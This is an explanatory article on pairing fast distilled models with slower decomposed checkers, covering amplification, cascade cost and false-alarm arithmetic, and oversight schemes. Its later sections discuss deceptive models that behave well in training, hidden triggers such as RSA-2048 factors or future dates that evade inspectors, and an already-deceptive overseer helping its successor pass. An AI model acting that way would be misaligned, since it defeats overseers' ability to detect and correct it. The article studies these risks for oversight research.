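# Fast distilled AI models checked by slower, decomposed verification

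## Fast models, decomposed reasoning and the idea of combining them

A language model, meaning a neural network trained to produce text, can answer a question in a single call, using billions of arithmetic operations that nobody can read directly. A slower way to use the same model is to split the question into smaller ones, get an answer to each, and combine the results. This takes more computing power, but it leaves intermediate answers that a person can read and dispute.

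Some AI systems combine a fast model, which produces every answer, with a separate, slower checker, which breaks some of those answers into parts and judges the parts. This is meant to recover readable reasoning where it matters most without producing it for every answer. Much of the vocabulary for such systems comes from AI safety researchers who, around 2018, started with the slow method and looked for ways to speed it up.

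### Splitting a question into parts

Factored cognition means solving or judging a task by splitting it into small questions, each answered without sight of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a 2018 talk from the non-profit research group Ought, describes a strict version. Each subquestion goes to a different person, who works in an isolated workspace with a limit of perhaps 15 minutes. That person sees only the subquestion and the answers to any further questions they ask. No one has time to build up a private understanding of the problem, so whatever the group works out has to appear in a written question or answer.

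Suppose a city publishes a report concluding that a new bus lane cut journey times by 12%, and someone wants to know whether that conclusion follows from the data. Five subquestions would go a long way:

| Subquestion | What the answerer sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the conclusion claim? | Summary page | The lane caused a 12% fall in journey times |
| What did the city measure? | Methods page | Bus times on the route for four weeks before the lane opened and four weeks after |
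| Do the measurements give 12%? | Results table | Yes, the average fell from 25 minutes to 22 |
| Did anything else change between the two periods? | Survey dates and a city calendar | Yes, the second period fell in the school holidays |
| What happened on similar routes without a lane? | Appendix | Times fell by 10% |

Whoever combines these answers can see that the arithmetic is right but the conclusion doesn't follow, because most of the fall also happened where there was no lane. A reader who disagrees can point to a particular row and perhaps show that someone misread the appendix.

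Ought later used the approach on real research papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes a workflow in which a developer starts with a trivial split of the question, compares the results with reference answers, finds the step that went wrong, and splits or repairs it.

Amplification applies the same idea to make a reasoner more capable, by letting it put many subquestions to copies of a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, define it step by step. A human H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁. The model X answers with A₁. H writes another subquestion, and after k of these H gives a final answer A. The combined system, which they write as Amplifyᴴ(X), leaves a transcript:

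(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

In the bus lane example, k is 5. The copies can also split their own subquestions. Ought's programming tutorial *Recursive amplification* numbers the levels. Depth 0 is a plain answer, depth 1 has one layer of subquestions, and depth 2 splits those subquestions again. With five subquestions at every split, depth 1 takes 6 answers in total, depth 2 takes 31 and depth 6 takes 19,531. The limit of repeated amplification is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers with help from a perfect imitation of that same person, who has the same help, and so on without end. Nobody can run HCH, but it gives researchers a precise ideal to compare real systems with.

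It is an open question whether every hard problem can be split up like this. Ought's example of a difficult case is a problem from the middle of a maths textbook. Readers normally reach it with concepts built up over many earlier exercises, and it isn't clear how a crowd of people with 15 minutes each could replace that. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a session from a 2023 AI safety course, gives another difficult case, the 1999 online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs. It also argues that decomposition would still be useful for verifying outputs even if it couldn't solve everything. A system that only checks answers relies only on this weaker claim. Checking the bus lane report took five short questions, whereas Christiano and colleagues' sketch of how to compare two transit system designs has more than 20 and is still incomplete.

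### What distillation keeps and what it loses

Generating a tree of 19,531 answers is far too slow for everyday use. Distillation avoids the delay by training one model to directly give the answers that a slower system or larger model produces.

The best-known parallel is AlphaGo Zero, the program for the board game Go that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, its single neural network looks at a position and outputs two things: a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 simulations per move during training, and arrives at better move probabilities (π). Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the quantity

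l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual winner of the game and the last term discourages very large weights. The middle term pulls the network's instant guess towards the result of the search. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

The network learned much of what search could do, but far from all of it. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, the network reached 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. The earlier AlphaGo version that defeated the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, and it used search.

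Christiano and colleagues run a similar loop on questions. They apply Amplifyᴴ(X) to many questions and train X to predict the final answer A from the question Q alone. Each time X improves slightly, so does the next amplified system, which X then learns from. A second model learns to imitate H, so the human doesn't have to write every subquestion. The rules of Go determine who won, but here the only standard for a good answer comes from how the human splits questions and combines the results. Their experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human. X learned from tens of thousands of example decompositions, though it used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training, which needed tens of millions of correct answers. As they acknowledge, these experiments don't show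 whether people can decompose messy real-world tasks.

Distillation loses the transcript. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", and that the model's own procedure will generally not mirror it. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But a model distilled from thousands of cases like the bus lane report would reply "no, it doesn't follow" in one call, and the reader would have no fifth row to look up.

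This is in tension with the original reason for factoring. Ought's 2018 talk recommended it for safety, because in a factored system a bad outcome can only result from a chain of steps that people endorsed. Later notes on the talk acknowledge that the trained network "only replicates the tree's input-output behavior", and suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to confirm that it does so faithfully. One reader asked why anyone would split up a question that a person could answer whole, if training then discards the tree. One possible reply is that decomposition can be used again after training, to check the fast model's answers.

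Current distillation work loses less than the 2018 scheme did, because the trained models usually still write out some reasoning. Aluru, Malik and Patankar (2025), in *SMAGDi*, compressed five debating models totalling 40 billion parameters into a 6-billion-parameter student that kept 88% of their accuracy. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, also distilled a debate into one model, which improved its performance by 4.8% on average but left it slightly behind the full debate. They trained on the debaters' reasoning as well as their conclusions, after a pilot in which training on final answers alone generalised poorly. But the student's text still comes from one model, so there are no separate critics whose objections a reader could look up.

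### Three senses of legibility

Legibility is how far a person or a weaker model can follow an output's reasoning and tell whether it is right. In practice people want at least three different things from it:

- evidence that the answer is right
- a readable argument for the answer
- an account of how the model actually reached the answer

A small example from *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows that a valid argument for a model's answer may not describe how the model reached it. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got there, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. A calculator supplies evidence that 95 is right.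 The school method is a valid argument for it, and a checker could go through it digit by digit and find no fault, but the network didn't use that method.

The same gap can appear when a model writes a long chain of thought before answering. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that such text reads like a description of the reasoning, but training often requires only that it help produce the final answer.

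Researchers measure legibility in different ways. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define it as whether a human can follow the text, so confused reasoning can still get full marks. They separately score coverage, which is whether the text includes every step a person would need to reach the same output. They leave out faithfulness to the model's internal process because nobody can yet measure it directly. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead gave two much weaker models growing portions of a strong model's reasoning and recorded how often they then got the answer right.

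The two methods can give very different results for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 99.7% for legibility with Emmons and colleagues' automated rater. In Roytburg and colleagues' test, it was the most accurate of twelve models but ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped weaker models. Accuracy and helpfulness had only a weak negative correlation overall (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first for helpfulness. Still, reasoning that people find easy to read may skip steps that a small model needs, which matters if the checker is a small model.

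A decomposed check of a finished output can supply evidence and a readable argument, but it can't show how the fast model reached that output, because it builds its argument afterwards from the output and the source material. A fully factored system can show how it reached its result, at least down to the level of individual calls, because its intermediate answers produced that result.

Evidence and a sound argument are enough if the worry is a mistaken claim about bus times, but if a model may be misbehaving on purpose, its reasoning often reveals more than its result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only actions and final outputs does far worse than monitoring the chain of thought. However, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought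 monitorability across the model lifecycle?*).

### The hybrid design

In its basic form the combined system works as follows, again with the bus lane report.

1. The fast model answers. It reads the report and replies, in one call, that the conclusion follows.
2. A screen, which is some cheap test, decides whether the answer needs a closer look. Most answers go straight to the user. This one could affect public spending, so the screen escalates it.
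3. The decomposed checker splits the answer into claims, steps or suspected errors and judges each separately. Here it works through the five subquestions, and the comparison with other routes counts against the answer.
4. The system releases the answer, corrects it or refuses to give it. In this case it sends a correction, with the five answers attached.

The user gets a better answer and a readable argument for it, but still doesn't know why the fast model got it wrong.

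This can fail in two obvious ways. The screen may pass a bad answer, which then never reaches the checker. Or the checker may lack the right question, as the bus lane report might well have passed without the row about other routes. How much the system costs to run and how many errors it catches depend on how often each failure happens and how often the screen sends answers to the checker.

The fast model can be a distilled copy of the checker, but it doesn't have to be. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a scheme in which an amplified version of a model inspects that model at intervals during training. Most working systems have only some of the parts, and they differ mainly in four ways.

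- How does the system select outputs? It might use a risk score, the type of action, a random sample or a user's request, or it might check everything. Selection decides which errors the checker has any chance of finding.
- Does the checker decompose? Some slow checkers simply have a larger model read the whole output and give a verdict. That can work well, but it replaces one opaque judgement with another.
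- When does the check happen? A check before release can stop a bad answer or action. A check afterwards can only lead to a correction, and a check during training can change the model itself.
- What record does it leave? It may be a single pass or fail, a verdict on each claim with the evidence for it, or a proof that a computer can verify. For the bus lane report, a bare "fail" would tell the city to look again, while the five answers would also tell it where.

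## What selective checking costs and how much it can catch

Checking only some outputs takes less compute than checking all of them, but some bad outputs go out unchecked. A few short formulas give the size of both effects, and a developer can estimate most of their inputs from a sample of past outputs.

### The cost of each output

A system has to generate and screen every output, but it runs the checker only on those it escalates. The average cost of an output is therefore

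C = g + s + e × k

where g is the cost of generating the output, s is the cost of the screen, e is the share of outputs that the screen escalates, and k is the cost of running the checker once.

Suppose the checker splits an answer into 20 claims and makes three model calls about each. If a call takes about as much compute as the original answer, k is 60 times g. If g is one unit, generating and checking every output takes 61 units per output, with no need for a screen. Checking only 5% of outputs takes an average of 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 units per output, plus a little for the screen. The screen has to use little compute because it runs on every output. A screen that took 3 units would double the compute used for checking.

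The same sum works for longer cascades. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) describes a program that detects faces by running up to 38 tests on each small patch of a photograph. The expected time per patch is the time for the first test, plus the time for the second multiplied by the share of patches that pass the first, and so on. Very few patches contain a face, so the program rejects most of them early. In a smaller trial, a cascade of ten simple tests ran almost ten times as fast as one large test using the same number of image features, with little difference in accuracy.

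Checking costs less in total than generation as long as e is below g/k. For the checker above, that means checking fewer than one output in 60, or 1.7%. Researchers working on amplification applied the same rule to training, where an overseer ten times as expensive as the model has to run on fewer than a tenth of the cases. In training, a model can apply what it learns from the checked cases to the rest, but a user who receives an unchecked answer doesn't benefit from checks on other answers. A developer may be willing to spend more on checking than on generation if mistakes are expensive.

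Average compute per output is a poor guide to how long any one user waits. If the system escalates 5% of outputs, most users notice no delay, but a few may wait 60 times as long unless the checker runs its calls in parallel. Some agent systems avoid the wait by checking in the background and undoing any step that fails the check.

### The catch rate

The system catches a bad output only if the screen escalates it and the checker then flags it. So the catch rate of the whole system is

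D = d₁ × d₂

where d₁ is the screen's catch rate and d₂ is the checker's catch rate on the bad outputs that the screen escalates. If both are 90%, the system catches 81%. A perfect checker would raise this to 90% and no further, since it never sees the other 10%.

For this reason, developers usually make screens oversensitive. Viola and Jones adjusted their first test until it found every face in a set of sample images, and accepted that it also passed half of the patches without a face. Losses add up across stages, so ten stages that each keep 99% of the faces they receive keep only about 90% together.

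### Rare errors and false alarms

Bad outputs are often rare, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs are bad, and the screen and the checker each catch 90% of the bad outputs they see and wrongly flag 5% of the good ones.

| Stage | Bad outputs | Good outputs | Share that is really bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
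| Escalated by the screen | 90 | 4,995 | about 1 in 57 |
| Flagged by the checker | 81 | about 250 | about 1 in 4 |

The checker runs on 5,085 outputs, so the average cost is again about 4 units. It removes most of the screen's false alarms, but three out of four of its own flags are still wrong. A higher catch rate would hardly help, because about three in four flags would still be wrong even if the checker caught all 90. Halving its false alarm rate would raise the share of correct flags to 39%.

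*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In its example, a small network writes a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% would be real. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills to argue that most people will have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

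Automated reference checkers have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for invented or garbled references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are bad, which the paper considers realistic, about one in every 6 to 10 flags from the best tools is correct, compared with fewer than one in 35 from the most aggressive. Access to databases raised GPT-5.1's catch rate from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though real papers are often missing from one database or another.

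A decomposed checker can easily make a similar mistake. Suppose it flags an answer whenever any of 20 claims fails, and it wrongly fails 1% of true claims. If those mistakes are independent, it will flag 18% of entirely correct answers. To flag only 5% of them, it could wrongly fail only about one true claim in 400. However, a person can dismiss a flag more quickly if it identifies the claim that failed.

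### Shared blind spots

The figures of 81 and 250 assume that the checker's errors are independent of the screen's, so the checker is no more likely to flag a good output that the screen wrongly flagged than any other good output. That assumption is doubtful if both are neural networks trained on similar text. If the checker repeated half of the screen's false alarms, it would flag about 2,500 good outputs, and only one flag in 32 would be right.

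If the screen and the checker miss exactly the same bad outputs, the checker catches all 90 that reach it, and the system catches 90% of bad outputs instead of the 81% it would catch if the misses were independent. But the checker can't find the other ten. Someone who ran both tests on everything, and acted if either raised a flag, would miss ten bad outputs in 100 instead of the one they would expect with independent misses.

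Errors that the checker shares with the fast model are a more serious problem. Developers may measure a checker on errors they planted, but a checker built on a similar model may miss the fast model's real errors because it makes the same ones. If its catch rate on these errors is 50% instead of the measured 90%, the system catches 45% of bad outputs instead of 81%. Decomposition doesn't necessarily fix this. In the bus lane example, if both models have the wrong dates for the school holidays, asking about the dates separately produces the same wrong answer. Looking at the city's calendar would correct it.

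There is good evidence that language models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three were statistically equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

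It is less clear whether a checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference for leading models. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was much lower, at 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

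A checker with a very different design may not help much either. Jev is a cheap judge that returns only probabilities, without written reasoning. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading texts with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated the error in 96% of their verdicts, against the 50% expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, which may explain part of the overlap. Still, a screen based on Jev's confidence would not have escalated these errors, and escalating them would rarely have helped. No cascade from Jev to one of these models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

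### Random audits

A system can also pick outputs at random and send them to the checker. This needs no screen, and the average cost is easy to set in advance. If b is the share of bad outputs, a the share audited and d the checker's catch rate, the chance of at least one detection in n outputs is

1 − (1 − b × a × d)ⁿ

Suppose one output in 1,000 has a fault, the system audits 1% of outputs, and the checker catches 80% of the faults it audits. Each output then has an 8 in a million chance of being caught as faulty, and the system needs about 375,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching even one fault. By then, it has released about 375 faulty outputs. If the fault affects one output in 20, about 7,500 outputs are enough.

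The chance that a random audit catches a single disastrous output is a × d, or 0.8%. Waiting longer makes no difference, because there is only one chance to catch it. Random audits can therefore find a model's recurring errors, but they will nearly always miss a one-off failure. The screen and checker in the earlier example would have an 81% chance of catching it if it resembled the errors they usually catch.

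Checking a smaller share of a model's answers saves money but delays certification in about the same proportion. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests a method for certifying that a model's error rate is below a chosen limit while the model is in use. The first certificate came after an average of 70 maths answers when every answer was checked, and after 705 when one in ten was checked.

Audits also help measure how well the screen works. A developer who checks only escalated outputs learns how often the screen raises false alarms, but nothing about what it misses. Checking a random sample of the outputs it let through gives an estimate of the misses, but the sample has to be large because few of those outputs are bad (10 of 94,915 in the base-rate example).

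### When a check is worth its cost

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the basic rule for when a pattern recognition program, which sorts inputs into categories, should decline to answer. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) explains it, the program should decline when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for declining, the program should answer only when its best guess is at least 90% likely to be right. Declining might mean ordering more medical tests or passing a caller to a human representative, to take two examples from *Learning with Rejection*.

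Franc and colleagues also prove that the same kind of rule, ranking inputs by expected loss and setting a cut-off, is the best strategy for two other goals. One is to answer as often as possible while keeping the average loss below a limit, and the other is to minimize that loss while answering a fixed share of inputs. A developer with a fixed checking budget can therefore start with the riskiest outputs and stop when the money runs out, without putting a price on every mistake.

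Later work on model cascades replaced declining with a call to a second, more expensive model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, show that the best policy is to call it when

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of the call, in the same units as a mistake. The rule is closely related to research on "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to hand a case to an expert.

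Low confidence from the first model isn't always a good reason to call the second. If c is 0.1, the call isn't worth making when the first model has a 60% chance of being right and the second has 65%. It is worth making when the chances are 80% and 95%, even though the first model is more confident than in the previous case. Confidence works well as a trigger when the second model is about equally reliable on everything. It can work badly when the second model is a specialist, when the answers treated as correct are unreliable, or when new inputs differ from the training data.

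A checker judges an answer and doesn't necessarily supply a better one, so the rule needs a term for false alarms. It is worth checking an output when

p × d × L > k + (1 − p) × f × F

where p is the chance that the output is bad, d and f are the checker's catch rate and false alarm rate, L is the loss from releasing a bad output, k is again the cost of the check, and F is the cost of wrongly flagging a good one.

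In the earlier example of 100,000 outputs, if L is 10,000 units and F is 200, checking a typical output avoids an expected loss of 9 units and costs about 70, including false alarms. Checking an output that the screen has escalated avoids about 160 units for the same cost. If L were 100,000, checking every output would be worthwhile in a system without a screen. In a system with a screen, checking the outputs it had cleared still wouldn't be worthwhile, because so few of them are bad.

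False alarms are especially harmful when the system acts on them automatically. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that checking only 3% of answers, instead of all of them, raised accuracy by 1.06 points and stopped checking from turning right answers into wrong ones. On the harder MATH500 problems, selective checking reached 76.3% accuracy. But giving the model more room for its first answer reached 76.0% and used 28% less text, so a developer should compare checking with that option too.

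A system can also choose between checkers. *BudgetVerify* (2026) describes a program that chooses, for each financial question, whether to skip checking, check lightly or solve the problem again in full. Across six models, a little checking improved accuracy a lot, and further checking brought smaller and smaller gains. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns which of several checkers to use for each output, while keeping wrong acceptances and wrong rejections under set limits.

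### What can trigger a check

In practice nobody knows p and L exactly for each output, so systems rely on simpler signals.

| Trigger | The system checks an output when | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | The fast model gives its answer a low probability | Confident mistakes |
| A separate screen | A small classifier or a set of rules rates the output as risky | Errors unlike those the screen was built for |
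| Disagreement | Repeated answers, or answers from different models, don't match | Mistakes that all the answers share |
| Stakes | The output could do serious harm, such as a large payment | Errors in outputs that seem routine |
| Chance | A random draw selects it | Rare and one-off errors |

The model's own confidence takes almost no extra computation to obtain, but it varies in how well it separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a correct verdict from Jev had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one 57% to 70% of the time on six sets of texts. On another set, made up of learners' essays, the figure was 49%, no better than chance.

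Measuring disagreement by generating four extra answers to every question adds 4 units per output, enough to run a 60-unit check on nearly 7% of outputs. Stakes can take less work to judge, since a simple rule can recognise a payment or a deleted file without estimating whether the model has made a mistake.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a fast test scores every output and a slow test, when used, gives the final result. If the scores are accurate probabilities that the outputs are correct, the best policy is to accept outputs above one threshold, reject those below a lower one, and send the rest to the slow test. This avoids the most slow tests when many scores are close to 0 or 1. If the fast test gave every output the same score, equal to the share of outputs that are correct, the scores would be accurate as probabilities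 but wouldn't help the system choose between outputs.

Their algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it runs, but it can do so only when it gets a result from the slower test. It therefore also sends a small random share of the high-scoring and low-scoring outputs to that test. Without these checks, it couldn't detect that it was accepting bad outputs with high scores. Random checks also help if a model may be misbehaving on purpose, because the model can't avoid them by making an output look safe.

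## Amplification with intermittent oversight: a slow overseer for its own distilled model

A model could behave well on every output that anyone samples and still cause a disaster the first time it meets an unusual situation. Checking individual outputs can do little to prevent this, so some safety researchers have proposed inspecting the model itself before people rely on it. Evan Hubinger, then at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described one such scheme in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The scheme adds regular inspections of the fast model to the loop of amplification and distillation, and the inspector is the same slow system that the fast model learns to imitate. Hubinger analyses the scheme but reports no experiments on it.

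### How the inspections fit into training

Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the amplified system, a human with access to a model M. Training then goes in rounds.

1. The developer freezes the current model, M₁, and takes the answers of Amp(M₁) as the training target.
2. Training distils those answers into a new model, M₂.
3. Amp(M₁) inspects M₂ for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour.
4. If M₂ passes, Amp(M₂) becomes the next target. If it fails, the developer fixes the problem or looks for a different approach.

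With unlimited data and training, the loop would arrive at HCH. In practice, M can play the human's role some of the time, perhaps more often when it is confident, which works like a small cascade inside the training loop.

The inspection is there because M₂ can give good answers in training for more than one reason. It may have learned to answer as Amp(M₁) would, or it may have learned some other goal and give the expected answers only because doing so gets it through training unchanged. Hubinger calls the second kind of model deceptive.

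The overseer can look for deception with interpretability methods, which Hubinger calls transparency tools, and with adversarial inputs, which are designed to provoke bad behaviour. If M₂ judged reports like the one about the bus lane, Amp(M₁) would look for a type of report on which M₂ would deliberately give a false verdict, or for signs in the network that M₂ distinguishes training from real use. Amp(M₁) wouldn't recheck M₂'s verdicts on particular reports.

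The scheme therefore has no screen. Each new training target triggers an inspection, so the overseer inspects every version of the model but not individual outputs. The overseer can decompose its task, since the human may put any number of subquestions to M₁, but Hubinger doesn't specify the subquestions. Because the inspection happens during training, it can stop a bad model before the model does any harm. But it only produces a judgement about the model, so someone who received the model's verdict on the bus lane would still have no argument for that verdict.

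Hubinger thinks the inspections have to be frequent, because a model that has become deceptive may start to hide it. Even with frequent inspections, deceptive reasoning may be too hard to spot directly, so the overseer could check for a simpler property that rules it out, such as myopia. A myopic model picks its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer HCH would give, and ignores what happens afterwards. It would have no reason to give a misleading answer now to pass a later inspection.

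### Whether the overseer is strong enough

Amp(M₁) is the system that M₂ learned to imitate, so the overseer is at least as strong as M₂'s target. If M₂ is no stronger than its target, the overseer is also at least as strong as M₂. Distilled models are often no stronger than their targets. For instance, AlphaGo Zero's network was much weaker alone than with the search it had learned from.

But Hubinger points out that M₂ could become stronger than its target by compressing what the target does. Suppose Amp(M₁) works through a tree of subquestions for every report, and M₂ discovers a general rule that gives the same verdicts in one call. M₂ might then apply the rule to reports that are too complicated for the tree. Hubinger adds that the scheme needs significant compression to be practical, so the guarantee is weakest when the scheme saves the most computation.

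Even a stronger overseer could fail, because hiding a fault may be easier than finding it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an example from Paul Christiano, who helped develop amplification, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a challenge. The model can easily recognise the factors by multiplying them, but nobody knew how to find them in a reasonable time. An overseer therefore couldn't construct the input that triggers the bad behaviour, but the model would misbehave as soon as somebody published the factors. A model could also use a much simpler trigger, such as a date later than any in its training data.

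Ordinary testing doesn't fill the gap. Hubinger considers a model that behaves acceptably at each step with some fixed but unknown probability, and treats every value of that probability as equally likely to begin with. If the model has behaved acceptably for t steps of training, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in n steps of use is

n / (t + n + 1)

After a million good steps in training, this is about 1% for 10,000 steps of use and about 50% for another million. Hubinger notes that the starting assumption is pessimistic. But the formula also assumes that training and use look the same to the model, and a deceptive model would be looking for differences between them.

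Christiano's way round this is to let the overseer reason about descriptions of situations, known as pseudo-inputs. Nobody has to factor RSA-2048 to consider the description "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, the overseer asks how likely a situation is to arise in use, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. The overall risk is then roughly the largest value, over all situations α, of

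P(α arises) × P(model misbehaves, given α)

If a situation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising and the model would misbehave in it half the time, the risk is at least 1 in 2,000. The overseer can't measure the chance of misbehavior by running the model on inputs that nobody can produce, so it has to work out that chance from the model's internals. Hubinger therefore regards transparency as the core problem.

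The overseer has to be trustworthy too. Amp(M₁) relies on M₁, and if M₁ is already deceptive, it may help M₂ pass. Hubinger suggests using an older version of the model that the developer has good reason to trust. That version can do a binary search through later ones to find where a fault first appeared, and the developer can retrain from just before that point. With 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten inspections. But an older version is also likely to be weaker, so it can't be too far behind the model it inspects.

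The overseer does have one advantage, because it can start out uncertain and reject any model it can't interpret well enough, without having to prove that the model is bad. But this works only if training can find a capable model that is transparent enough for the overseer to approve, which Hubinger considers the most critical condition. Otherwise the overseer will reject good models along with bad ones, and the developer will never get past the first few rounds.

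### Knowing what the model knows

An overseer may be more capable overall than the model it oversees and still lack a fact it needs to judge the model's output. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. In an early example, an agent is asked to write an original story but copies one from an obscure book. An overseer that hasn't read the book may rate the story highly. To judge an output properly, the overseer needs all the relevant information the model has.

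William Saunders proposed a partial answer in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If the overseer has any chance of detecting a forbidden action, the developer can make up for a low chance with a large penalty. Suppose the overseer compares each story with one book, chosen at random from a library of 10,000 that includes the original, and the agent earns one point for a story that passes. A penalty of more than 9,999 points would then give copying a negative expected score. This gives the right incentive to an agent that wants reward and knows it is copying, but the agent could take a very long time to learn from a penalty that appears once in 10,000 cases. The method doesn't help with the RSA-2048 trigger, which the overseer has practically no chance of setting off during training.

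Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define what it would mean for an overseer to be well enough informed. A neural network doesn't come with a list of its beliefs, so the definition covers every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to it. Given a chess program, for example, an observer could assume that it is trying to win and work out from its moves which positions it must consider good. An overseer is universal if we would trust its answers over any beliefs that someone could attribute to the system it oversees. In symbols, this requires

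E[X | Φ] = E[Eₐ(X) | Φ]

where X is any quantity, E is our own expectation, Eₐ(X) is the overseer's estimate of X, and Φ is any information about what the overseer and the model believe. Suppose the overseer estimates that the bus lane cut journey times by 2%, and the model's estimate is 12%. If the overseer meets the condition, someone who hears both figures should expect about 2%.

The definition depends on whose expectation E is. If Alice oversees a model and Christiano knows things that Alice doesn't, she can't be universal from his point of view. The definition also describes trust, so it doesn't guarantee truth. Christiano accepts this because he aims to address a particular reason for expecting trouble. If a model made a plan to trick a universal overseer, we wouldn't expect the plan to work, though it still might.

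The condition is demanding because the overseer can't ignore methods that it doesn't understand. For example, a computer might search through many programs for one that labels photographs correctly, then use it on new photographs. The program's past accuracy is good evidence for its new labels, even if nobody knows how it works, so the overseer has to know everything that those labels imply. This may be manageable if the program applies a few rules of deduction. The overseer can see that the rules fit the training data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow them to the same answer. It is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom, because the overseer must work out which facts about atoms amount to facts about the people in the room.

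Christiano was mainly interested in an overseer only slightly more powerful than the model, perhaps one that could inspect the model's workings and training data. But he thought none of the practical versions available would plausibly be universal without further ideas.

In an online discussion, Christiano wrote that amplification would probably need to replicate or verify all or most of the cognitive work that a model does implicitly. The example was a network that predicts a property of a molecule. The network may learn a shortcut, while deriving the same prediction from the laws of physics could take an enormous tree of small questions. An overseer that had to build such a tree for every molecule would use up all the computation that distillation had saved.

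Verifying the shortcut once as a rule that applies to every answer could take much less work per answer. If an inspection takes as much work as producing a billion answers, and the model gives 100 billion answers before it is replaced, the inspection adds 1% to the work per answer. The overseer doesn't have to repeat the whole search that produced the rule. Similarly, someone who fits a straight line to a set of points can read off its slope without redoing the calculation by hand. But some shortcuts may have no internal structure that anyone can follow, and Christiano thought those would need a separate argument that they are safe.

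Reading a model's internals could also miss a problem that arose earlier. In Hubinger's example, from *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), a deceptive system is replaced by a table of its answers to every possible question. The table gives the same harmful answers but does no reasoning, so an inspector who looked only for deceptive reasoning would find none. Hubinger thinks distilling an unsafe teacher could produce a similar model. The overseer would therefore need to understand the process that produced M₂ as well as M₂ itself.

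### Training against the check

In intermittent oversight, the inspection decides whether a model may continue, but it doesn't directly adjust the model. Hubinger's next proposal, relaxed adversarial training, makes the overseer's judgement part of what the model learns from. Training then reduces two things together, which in simplified form add up to

distance from Amp(M)'s answers + λ × Amp(M)'s estimate of the chance of catastrophe

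where λ sets how much weight the second term gets. The word "relaxed" refers to pseudo-inputs, since the overseer only has to describe a dangerous situation and doesn't have to produce it.

Penalizing the model throughout training could prevent deception from developing. An inspection at the end of a round may come too late if the model has already learned to conceal its reasoning. The penalty should also make the model more likely to pass inspection, which matters if few models are naturally transparent enough. The disadvantage is that the overseer has to work far more often.

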